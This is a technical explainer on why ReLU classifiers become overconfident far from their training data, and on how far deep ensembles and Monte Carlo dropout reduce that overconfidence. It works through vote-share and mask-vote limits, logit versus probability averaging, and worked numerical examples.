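# Do deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout cure the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data?

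## ReLU classifiers, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each class. Many such networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. ReLU classifiers are often very accurate on inputs that resemble their training data. As inputs move far from that data, the probability of some class climbs towards 1, even though the training data provide no evidence about those inputs. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are two widely used ways to estimate such networks' uncertainty. Both replace one network's prediction with an average over many, and their inventors hoped that the average would be unsure far from the training data.

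Overconfidence far from the training data matters wherever low confidence is supposed to trigger a fallback, such as a doctor's second look at a diagnosis or a backup sensor in a car. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) treated low confidence far from the data as a minimal requirement for any classifier and proved that ReLU networks almost always fail to meet it.

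### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier with C classes produces C raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_C. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It is at least 1/C, and it equals 1/C only when all the logits are equal.

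Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels, so only the gaps between logits matter. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doubles the gaps and raises the top probability to 0.87, and wider gaps push it closer to 1. With two classes and a gap g between their logits, the top probability, or confidence, is 1/(1 + exp(−|g|)).

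### Linear regions

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the ReLU to every entry. For any particular input, each hidden unit is either on (its value passes through) or off (the ReLU sets it to zero). As long as this on/off pattern stays the same, every ReLU is just a multiplication by 1 or 0, so the layers combine into a single matrix V and a single vector a. The logits are then Vx + a, which is an affine function of the input x, meaning linear apart from a constant offset.

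Inputs that produce the same on/off pattern make up one linear region, and V and a are constant within it. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality that bounds the region, so the region is a convex polytope, and the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Convolutions, residual connections, average and max pooling, and the leaky ReLU preserve this structure, so a large share of standard image classifiers have it.

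A toy network with one input x, two hidden units and two classes can have the logit gap 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3). Below x = 1 both units are off and the gap is zero. Between 1 and 3 the gap rises with slope 2. Above 3 the second unit is also on, so the slope drops to 1 and the gap equals x + 1. No other unit changes the slope after that. If the training data all lie between 0 and 4, they determine the slope near x = 4, and the network extends it without limit, so the gap reaches 101 at x = 100.

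### Why confidence tends to 1

Scaling an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin along a ray. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every x, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1 as α grows, provided that no region's matrix V contains two identical rows.

The proof starts with geometry. A ray cannot leave a linear region and re-enter it later, because the region is convex and would have to contain everything in between. With finitely many regions, the ray can change region only finitely many times, so from some α onwards it stays in one outer region for good. In that region the logit of class k is αuₖ + bₖ, where the slope uₖ is row k of V multiplied by x, and bₖ is entry k of a. Number the classes so that class 1 has the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z₁) gives

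p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(u₁ − uₖ) + bₖ − b₁))

with the sum running over all the other classes k. Each difference u₁ − uₖ is positive, so every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero and p₁ tends to 1. The biases do not grow with α and have no influence on the limit.

For a two-class case, let the slopes differ by 0.5 per unit of α and let there be no bias. The confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)):

| α | Logit gap | Confidence |
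|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

A bias of −3 against the steeper class would only delay this, because the gap would cross zero at α = 6 and then grow as before.

The condition on rows guarantees a single largest slope for almost every x. If the rows for two classes differ, their slopes tie only on a hyperplane, which has zero volume. If the rows are identical, the two classes tie throughout the region and can share the probability at any distance. Hein and colleagues thought this very unlikely in a normally trained network, and pointed out that it would exempt only that region from the result. The toy network has such a region on its left side, where both units are off, both classes have slope zero, and the confidence stays at one half however far x moves.

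At least one trained network behaves the same way. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested several classifiers on inputs that moved farther and farther from photographs in random directions. Confidence stayed low for GOOD, a classifier trained to have provably low confidence around unfamiliar inputs. In every outer region they examined, all the units in its last hidden layer output zero, which leaves the logits constant. Every other model they tested, except their own modified design, went to full confidence.

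The distances can be modest. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixel values have a maximum, so most of those scaled inputs are no longer valid images, and the theorem does not apply directly to a bounded domain. Tables of measurements often have no such maximum. For that setting, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that when a single feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed, a ReLU classifier's prediction converges, under mild conditions, to a fixed value.

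Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not cure it far from the training data. It divides all logits by a constant T, which changes each slope u along a ray to u/T, so the confidence rises more slowly to the same limit. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout instead estimate uncertainty from the differences between networks.

### How to build a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe:

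1. Choose the number of networks M (they recommend five by default) and give each one its own random starting weights.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffled at random. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies.
3. Optionally, add adversarial training: shift each training input by a small step, about 1% of the input range, in a direction that raises the loss, and train on the shifted copy as well.
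4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities class by class, with equal weights.

Deep ensembles average their members' softmax probabilities rather than their logits. Older ensemble methods often use bagging, which trains each model on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and random initialization and data shuffling already gave good results.

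There is reason to expect a deep ensemble to be less certain on unfamiliar inputs. All M networks fit the same data, so they must give similar answers near it, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. If one network gives a class probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 0.55, which is much less certain than either. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore expected predictions closer to uniform when a network trained on digits receives pictures of letters, but they admitted that it is not obvious when or why an ensemble should produce good uncertainty estimates.

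### How to run Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. It sets a new random selection of units to zero for each training input. Engineers normally switch it off after training and rescale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Given a new input, one draws a random mask (a list of which units to zero), runs the thinned network and records its probabilities, then repeats this with new masks and averages the results. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, and the runs can be done in parallel.

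Gal and Ghahramani expected uncertain predictions because they saw dropout as approximately Bayesian. A Bayesian model averages its predictions over a probability distribution of the weight settings that are plausible given the data. They showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation of this distribution for a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process, with each mask giving a sample from the approximation. They illustrated the benefit with a sketch of a two-class problem. Well past the data, putting a single fitted curve through the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1, whereas putting a widening band of plausible curves through it gives a much less certain answer.

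They had some evidence that the band widens. When they trained a ReLU network on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the spread of its dropout predictions kept growing beyond the end of the training record. With tanh units, which level off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded. But this was regression, where the network predicts a number and no softmax squeezes the output, so it offers only indirect support for classifiers.

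Ulmer and Cinà describe both methods with one formula, which averages the probabilities from K networks, here called members. Ensemble members are trained separately and have their own weights, while dropout members are copies of one network with some units set to zero. Zeroing a unit only puts another zero into the product of matrices, so each dropout member is still a ReLU network with finitely many linear regions of its own.

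### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout aim to capture epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model that enough data would remove. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations themselves. If a training set contains many smudged digits that half the annotators read as 1 and half as 7, the uncertainty about such a digit is aleatoric. A prediction of 50% for each is correct, and more examples will not make it more certain. A letter shown to the same classifier raises epistemic uncertainty, because the training data contain nothing like it. According to *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities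 were spread over several classes.

A single softmax output cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since a 50–50 split between 1 and 7 might reflect a smudged digit or the model's ignorance. Comparing the outputs of several ensemble members can separate them, at least in principle. If all the members give 50–50, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, whereas if half are sure of 1 and half are sure of 7, it looks epistemic.

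Researchers disagree about that last reading. *Position* (2025) considers a case where only two candidate models remain and they contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then high if defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if defined by how many plausible models are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic leads to contradictions. The plain definition still works well enough for inputs far from all training data. More data there would change the prediction, so a good method should report high epistemic uncertainty.

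### Full and partial cures

A full cure would make confidence fall to 1/C, an equal probability for each of the C classes, as the input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training points, have this property. Meinke and Hein (2019) obtained it for ReLU networks in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* by combining the classifier with estimates of the density of familiar and unfamiliar data around the input.

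A partial cure would hold the confidence to some limit below 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a two-class ReLU network reaches this standard when its weights follow a Gaussian distribution instead of taking single values. Under their approximation, a logit gap with mean αu and variance α²v gives a confidence of

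1 / (1 + exp(−α|u| / √(1 + πα²v/8)))

The numerator and denominator of the inner fraction both grow in proportion to α, so the fraction approaches a constant. With a mean slope of 0.5, as in the table above, and a standard deviation of 0.5, the confidence levels off near 0.83. A smaller standard deviation would put the limit much closer to 1, so a "partial cure" may reduce confidence enough to be a useful warning or hardly reduce it at all. A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a term whose variance grows with the cube of α. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, and the confidence falls to 1/C in the limit.

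Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout include no such term. They average the predictions of ordinary ReLU networks, and the theorem applies to each network separately. Along almost every ray, each network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The remaining question is whether the averaged prediction can still be uncertain.

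## What averaging several ReLU networks does far from the data

Far enough from the data, averaging several ReLU networks gives each class a probability close to the fraction of networks that predict it. The average can therefore stay uncertain at any distance, but only along rays where the networks end up predicting different classes.

### The vote-share limit

Take an ensemble of M members and an input x, and write pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(αx) for the probability that member m gives to class k at the scaled input αx. The ensemble's probability for class k is the mean

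p̄ₖ(αx) = (1/M) · Σ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(αx)

with the sum running over the members. By the single-network theorem, for almost every x the probabilities of member m tend to 1 for one class and to 0 for all the others. Call the winning class the member's vote. Every term in the sum then tends to 1 or 0, and the mean tends to

vₖ = (number of members that vote for class k) / M

which is the vote share of class k. The ensemble's confidence is the largest of the averaged probabilities, so it tends to the largest vote share. The words "almost every" survive the averaging. Each member has its own set of exceptional inputs with zero volume, and finitely many such sets still have zero volume together.

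If all the members predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence tends to 1 far from the data, and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. If three of five members predict one class and two predict another, the confidence tends to 0.6.

In the limit, each of the M members adds exactly 1/M to the average probability of the class it predicts. This holds even though a member whose two steepest logits have slopes of 5 and 0 approaches full confidence much sooner than one with slopes of 0.50 and 0.49. Any uncertainty the individual members had near the data has disappeared by then, so the only uncertainty left in the average comes from disagreement between members about the class.

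Averaging guarantees that, at every distance from the data, the ensemble's confidence is at most the average of its members' confidences, because no class's mean probability can exceed the mean of the members' top probabilities. Along a ray, however, the members' average confidence climbs to 1, so this bound barely limits the ensemble's confidence far from the data, where a limit would be useful.

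Some networks don't approach probability 1 for any class far from the data. GOOD, the classifier with constant logits in its outer regions, is an example. The ensemble's prediction tends to the average of its members' limiting probabilities, so such a member contributes its fixed probabilities to that average. Suppose there are three classes and five members. If four members' probabilities for class B tend to 1 and the fifth member gives each class 1/3, the ensemble's confidence in B tends to (4 + 1/3)/5, or about 0.87.

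### How low the confidence can go

When M members vote on C classes, at least one class receives M/C votes or more. Votes are whole numbers, so the leading class has at least ⌈M/C⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. The lowest possible limit is therefore ⌈M/C⌉/M:

| Members | 2 classes | 3 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
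| 30 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

Far from the data, the confidence of a five-member ensemble, the default size in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' work, cannot fall below 0.6 with two classes or 0.2 with ten. With a thousand classes the minimum is still 0.2, while an even spread over the classes would give 0.001. Removing the overconfidence completely requires the number of members M to be a multiple of the number of classes C, and the members' votes to split exactly evenly along almost every ray. The deep ensemble method does not enforce such a split.

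Even a little disagreement partly cures the overconfidence. If one of five networks predicts a different class from the other four, the ensemble's confidence tends to 0.8 far from the data instead of 1. With the Gaussian weights of Kristiadi and colleagues, the two-class limit is always below 1, whereas an ensemble's confidence tends to 1 along every ray where all its members predict the same class.

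Even when members vote at random, the largest share of the vote is usually above its minimum. Suppose that five members each pick one of ten classes independently and with equal probability. They all pick different classes with probability 0.30, which gives the minimum of 0.2. The largest share is 0.4 with probability 0.61 and 0.6 with probability 0.08, and higher shares are very rare. The expected largest share is about 0.36, more than three times the uniform value of 0.1. With two classes, the expected largest share is about 0.69, and all five members agree by chance on one ray in 16.

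Adding members to an ensemble can reduce its overconfidence far from the data, but only up to a point. The vote shares of M members are the average of the shares obtained by leaving out each member in turn, and the maximum of an average is never more than the average of the maxima. If the members are independent draws from the same training procedure, adding one therefore cannot raise the expected largest share. As the ensemble grows, the shares converge to the probabilities that the procedure produces a network voting for each class on that ray, so any tendency the networks share remains. If 70% of the networks the procedure could produce would vote for the same class, even an ensemble of a million members has a limiting confidence of about 0.7 along the ray.

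So the limit alone allows anything from an even spread to complete certainty, depending on the ray and the networks. Experiments on small synthetic problems agree with this. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) found that none of the deep-learning methods they tested, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, gave uncertainties that consistently reflected missing data.

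### Five members and three classes

The path to the limit can be uneven. Consider five invented members with classes A, B and C, each already in its outer region at α = 1. Every member has a bias of 3 in favour of A and no bias for the other two classes, so all five prefer A near the data. They differ in their slopes:

| Member | Slopes for A, B, C | Probabilities at α = 1 | At α = 10 | At α = 100 |
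|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.1, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 1.1 | 0.84, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
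| Average | | 0.89, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.47, 0.32, 0.21 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |

The class with the largest slope is A for one member, B for three and C for one, so the confidence must tend to 0.6. It starts at 0.89, falls to 0.47 at α = 10, reaches its minimum near α = 15, where A and B each have a probability of about 0.40, and is back up to 0.60 at α = 100. At the minimum, the predictions of members 1, 2 and 3 have already converged, member 4 is shifting towards B, and member 5 still gives A the highest probability.

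The distance at which a member's prediction settles depends on its bias as well as its slopes. For one of these members to give B a probability of about 99%, B's logit must make up the bias of 3 and then lead by about 4.6, a total gain of about 7.6. In member 2, B gains 1 per unit of α and reaches 99% at about α = 7.6. In member 5, it gains only 0.1 per unit, so it reaches 99% at about α = 76.

Low confidence at a moderate distance may therefore disappear farther out. If members 1 and 3 had also moved towards B, but at different rates, the ensemble would have been unsure at moderate distances and certain farther out. Confidence can also fall with distance, because members that share a bias at α = 10 may disagree at α = 100. We therefore can't infer the limit from a test at one distance, or the result of that test from the limit.

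### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Engineers sometimes average the members' logits instead of their probabilities, which is how *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes a deep ensemble. Near the data, the choice may matter little. The ensembles compared in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) included both kinds of average and had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Far from the data, whether disagreement among the members can limit the ensemble's confidence depends on which average is used.

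The averaged logits are affine wherever linear regions from all M members overlap. These overlaps are convex and finite in number, so the averaged logits form another piecewise affine function, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues covers any classifier of that form. Along a ray, the slope for each class is the mean of the members' slopes. The probability of the class with the largest mean slope tends to 1, unless two or more classes tie for the largest.

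In the example, the mean slopes are 0.20 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.30 for C. The two averages give these confidences:

| α | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.9997 |

The difference arises because adding logits has the same effect as multiplying the members' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) states the equivalent result for averages, where averaging logits corresponds to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities. In a product, a near-zero probability from any one member can bring a class's score close to zero before rescaling. Far from the data, every member gives a near-zero probability to every class except the one it predicts, and the class with the largest product receives nearly all the probability after rescaling.

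When logits are averaged, a single member with a steep slope can also determine the prediction. If member 3's slope for C were 3.1 instead of 1.1, the mean slope for C would be 0.70, and the probability of C computed from the averaged logits would tend to 1, although only one of the five members predicts C. The averaged probabilities would still tend to 0.6 for B.

Averaging logits can be useful for other purposes, such as improving accuracy. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared averaging logits with averaging probabilities on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions, using ensembles of two to eight models that each take only one kind of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size. Averaging raw probabilities was worst, and calibrating each model with its own temperature before averaging the probabilities came in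 between. These temperatures would not help far from the data, because they don't change which class each model votes for.

*HEDGE* (2026), a system that detects AI-generated images with five models, uses a weighted average of logits because the softmax squeezes large logit differences into nearly identical probabilities, which can obscure disagreement. This concern is fair when the models favor the same class with very different confidence, since their probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.99999. Along a ray, however, averaging the logits hides disagreement, because the members' opposing slopes partly cancel and α multiplies whatever difference remains.

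The two ways of averaging also differ in how heavily a wrong answer is penalized. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If an input at α = 100 in the example belongs to A, the members' average loss is about 46, because four of them give A a tiny probability. Averaged logits have a loss of 15, which keeps growing with distance. Averaged probabilities have a loss of 1.6, which stays the same farther out because member 1 alone keeps the averaged probability of A at 0.2. If the input belongs to B, averaged logits do better, with a loss of almost zero, compared with 0.5 for averaged probabilities.

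*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves that the cross-entropy of averaged probabilities is always less than the members' average cross-entropy. This result doesn't cap the loss of the averaged probabilities, which grows without limit far from the data unless at least one member predicts the true class.

### Ulmer and Cinà's theorem

Ulmer and Cinà proved a related result that covers both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They were interested in settings such as healthcare, where the distribution of a measurement can drift over time. They multiply one feature d by a growing factor and keep the others fixed, instead of scaling the whole input. The feature must start at a nonzero value, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

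Their main assumption concerns the linear region in which each member finally ends up. The member's matrix V in that region must have no zero entries, which means that every feature affects every logit. The matrices may differ from member to member. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Each member's scaled input eventually stays in one linear region, by the same convexity argument that applies to rays.
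2. In that region, every logit is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in feature d, so scaling the feature drives every logit to plus or minus infinity.
3. The softmax saturates. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that the gradient of every class probability, meaning its rate of change with respect to all the input features, shrinks to zero.
4. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and its length is at most their average length. The averaged probabilities therefore have a vanishing gradient too.
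5. The chain rule extends this to scores that depend on the members' probabilities.

The theorem covers four such scores: the confidence of the average, the entropy of the average, the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, and the class variance, which is how much the members' probabilities for a class vary, averaged over the classes. Under the assumption, each score converges to a fixed value as the feature grows.

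A vanishing gradient does not guarantee that a score converges. For example, the slope of sin(ln α) shrinks to zero as α grows, but the function keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. The four scores do converge, for a simpler reason. Once a member has reached its last region, the difference between any two of its logits is an affine function of the scaling factor, so it either stays constant or tends to plus or minus infinity. The member's probabilities converge in both cases, and so do the scores, because they are continuous functions of the members' probabilities. This argument requires no condition on V and holds for rays as well as single features.

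The entropy proof also has a small gap. It assumes that the logarithm of the averaged probability stays bounded while the gradient it multiplies vanishes. For a class with no votes, the logarithm tends to minus infinity. The product still vanishes, because the logarithm's magnitude grows only in proportion to the scaling factor while the gradient shrinks exponentially.

### Constant scores and confident scores

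Ulmer and Cinà concluded from the theorem that such methods cannot reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs, which is more than the theorem proves. Scores can be constant far from the data whether overconfidence is fully cured, partly cured or not cured at all. For example, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 1/C everywhere has constant scores and the lowest possible confidence. The confidence of the radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues studied also levels off, at 1/C.

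Ulmer and Cinà objected to any plateau because they expected a reliable detector to become steadily more uncertain as inputs move away. A score that has levelled off cannot be used to distinguish α = 100 from α = 10,000, but that seldom matters for an alarm. In the example with five members, the confidence is 0.89 at α = 1 and levels off at 0.60, so an alarm that sounds below 0.75 would sound at α = 100 and at every greater distance. If all five members had voted for B, the confidence would have levelled off at 1 and the alarm would have stayed silent.

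The height of the plateau therefore matters. Ulmer and Cinà left its relation to the diversity of the members unexplored, though their plots suggested that it depends on disagreement. The vote shares determine this height. When a single feature grows, each member votes for the class whose logit rises fastest along that feature, and the ensemble's confidence approaches the largest vote share. The other features affect only the biases, which drop out in the limit, and which outer region the input ends up in.

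Ulmer and Cinà's separate result for single networks is a stronger warning about overconfidence. It extends the single-network theorem from scaling a whole input to scaling one feature. If the entries of column d of V are all different, one class has the steepest logit as feature d is scaled, and its probability tends to 1. This result carries over to the ensemble's confidence only on paths where the members agree.

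### Decision boundaries parallel to an axis

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability. Near it, a small change in the input can change the probabilities a lot. Ulmer and Cinà's plots show this as bands where the gradient stays large far from the data. Increasing one feature normally moves an input out of such a band, but if the boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis, the input stays inside. Ulmer and Cinà explained that this case violates their assumption because V then contains zero entries.

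When each class has its own logit, confidence can stay constant as a feature grows even if that feature's coefficients in the logits are not zero. Take a two-class classifier with features x₁ and x₂ whose logits in the outer region are x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂. Its decision boundary is the x₁ axis, where x₂ = 0. Increasing x₁ raises both logits equally and leaves their gap at 4x₂. At x₂ = 0.25, the confidence is 0.73 and its gradient with respect to x₂ is 0.79, however large x₁ becomes.

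V has no zero entries here, so the theorem's assumption holds, but the gradient does not vanish. The error is in the third step of the proof, which lets one logit go to infinity while the others stay fixed. In this classifier, both logits go to infinity together. Dropping x₁ from both logits would give 2x₂ and −2x₂, which puts two zeros into V without changing any of the probabilities. The relevant condition is that the entries in column d differ between classes. Ulmer and Cinà impose it when they prove that one class takes all the probability, but not when they prove that the gradient vanishes.

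The same classifier becomes overconfident along almost every ray. Scaling both features by α makes the gap 4αx₂, which grows with α unless x₂ is zero. Only rays along the boundary have x₂ = 0, and they make up a negligible share of all directions. Scaling a single feature, however, always moves the input parallel to that feature's axis, so two equal entries in that feature's column affect every input that ends up in the region.

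In an ensemble, such a member splits its vote among the classes. If two members vote for class 1, two vote for class 2 and the fifth stays at 0.73 for class 1, the ensemble's confidence tends to 2.73/5, or about 0.55. This is below the floor of 0.6 for five members and two classes, because that floor assumes that every member gives its whole vote to one class.

Ulmer and Cinà expected violations of their assumption to be rare. In one of their plots, about 6.3% of the points had a matrix with at least one zero entry, and all of those points lay in one outer region. Two entries should also rarely be exactly equal after training, unless a feature has no effect in the region. In practice, though, nearly equal entries can be enough to keep confidence low. If the gap between two logits grows by 0.001 for each unit of the scaling factor, a two-class member that starts at 50% confidence needs a factor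 of about 4,600 to reach 99%, and few real measurements go that far out of range.

The arguments assume piecewise affine logits and features that can grow without limit, which excludes categorical features such as blood type. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that behaves like it for very large positive and negative inputs. Ulmer restated the theorem under the same assumptions in a thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), and explained why it is harder to extend to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their attention layers make it difficult to show that logits keep rising or falling, and their input is a sequence of vectors representing pieces of words, so there is no single feature to scale.

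## What sampling dropout masks does far from the data

Monte Carlo dropout behaves like an ensemble with one member for every possible mask. Far from the data, the probability it gives to a class approaches the chance that a network with a randomly drawn mask predicts that class. All these networks share one set of trained weights, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

### The mask-vote limit

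If dropout can zero N units, there are 2^N masks, and each one leaves a ReLU network that votes for one class along almost every ray. Weighting each vote by the probability of its mask, the average for class k tends to

πₖ = P(class k has the largest slope under a random mask)

This is the vote-share limit again, with the probability of a mask in place of 1/M.

Running all 2^N networks is infeasible, so in practice one samples T masks and estimates πₖ as the fraction of the resulting networks that predict class k. The standard error is √(πₖ(1 − πₖ)/T). Ten runs, which Gal and Ghahramani considered reasonable, give a noisy estimate. If the leading class has πₖ = 0.84, the standard error is 0.12, and all ten networks predict that class about 17% of the time. In those cases the estimated confidence tends to 1, although the true limit is 0.84. Using a hundred masks reduces the standard error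 to about 0.04.

Masks that cut every path from the input are an exception. If a mask zeroes a whole layer and no skip connection bypasses it, the logits no longer depend on x, and the member gives the same probabilities at every distance. Zeroing only the units that are active in the outer region has the same effect there. With 100 such units and a dropout rate of 0.5, this happens with probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With five, it happens about once in 32 draws, which keeps the averaged confidence slightly below 1 even when all the other masks agree.

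### The limit for two classes

With two classes, the gap between the logits under a given mask is αU + B far enough out, where the slope U and the offset B vary from mask to mask. If U has mean m and standard deviation s over the masks, then αU, the growing part of the gap, has mean αm and standard deviation αs. Moving farther out multiplies αU by the same factor for every mask, so the fraction of masks for which it falls on each side of zero stays the same.

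If U is roughly normally distributed, the confidence therefore tends to about

Φ(|m|/s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, meaning the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A ratio of 0 gives 0.5, a ratio of 1 gives 0.84, and a ratio of 3 gives 0.999. The only approximation is the normal shape of U. Apart from masks with zero slope, the limit is exactly the probability that U has the more common sign.

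### One hundred units in the last layer

The ratio is easy to calculate when dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. Suppose that layer has 100 units. Along the ray, unit i adds an amount cᵢ to the slope of the gap, equal to the growth rate of its output times the difference between its weights for the two classes. With a dropout rate r, a mask keeps each contribution with probability 1 − r and removes it otherwise, so

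m = (1 − r) · Σcᵢ and s = √(r(1 − r) · Σcᵢ²)

|m|/s = √((1 − r)/r) · |Σcᵢ| / √(Σcᵢ²)

Many implementations also scale up the surviving units to compensate for the dropped ones. This multiplies m and s by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

At r = 0.5 the first factor is 1. If all 100 contributions equal +1, their sum is 100 and the square root of their summed squares is 10, so the ratio is 10. The formula then gives a confidence that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²³. The network predicts the leading class under every mask except the one that zeroes all 100 units, where it predicts neither class.

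If 55 units contribute +1 and 45 contribute −1, the sum falls to 10 and the square root of the sum of squares stays at 10, so the ratio is 1 and the confidence is about 0.84. In a direct count, about 81.6% of the masks have a positive slope, 13.6% a negative slope and 4.8% a slope of exactly zero, which also gives a confidence of 0.840 if the zero-slope masks are neutral between the classes. Without dropout, the same network would become completely certain along this ray, because its slope is +10.

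Whether dropout reduces overconfidence therefore depends on how much the units of a single network push its output in opposite directions. Along a ray where they all push it in the same direction, dropout doesn't help.

### Shared weights

Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own contributions, so two members can have slopes of opposite sign. Last-layer dropout can remove a contribution but never reverse it. If every cᵢ is positive, no mask can produce a negative slope, whatever the dropout rate. If the signs are mixed, a mask changes the sign of the slope only when it removes enough of the dominant contributions for the opposing ones to outweigh those that remain.

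If the signs were random, then for many units of comparable size |Σcᵢ|/√(Σcᵢ²) would behave like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the limiting confidence would be spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 over different rays, averaging 0.75. Training makes the units' contributions reinforce each other along directions that separate the classes, so this is a benchmark rather than a prediction. It fits best on rays largely unrelated to those directions.

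Widening the layer raises the confidence further if the balance of contributions stays the same. With 550 units on one side and 450 on the other, the ratio rises from 1 to 3.2 and the confidence to 0.999. By the law of large numbers, removing a random half of a thousand units changes their overall balance very little.

### The dropout rate

The rate enters through the factor √((1 − r)/r). Holding the trained weights fixed, it has this effect on the limiting confidence:

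| Dropout rate | Ratio, 55 against 45 | Confidence, 55 against 45 | Average confidence, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.977 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

An engineer who picks a dropout rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, perhaps because it gives better accuracy, removes most of the uncertainty that dropout would have shown far from the training data. Dropout users have noticed this sensitivity to the rate in other settings. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes much of the method's poorer calibration compared with ensembles to it. A tutorial, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), found that Monte Carlo dropout was unstable when the rate, the length of training or the size of the network changed, and that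 it had difficulty detecting out-of-distribution inputs throughout.

### Where the dropout layers go

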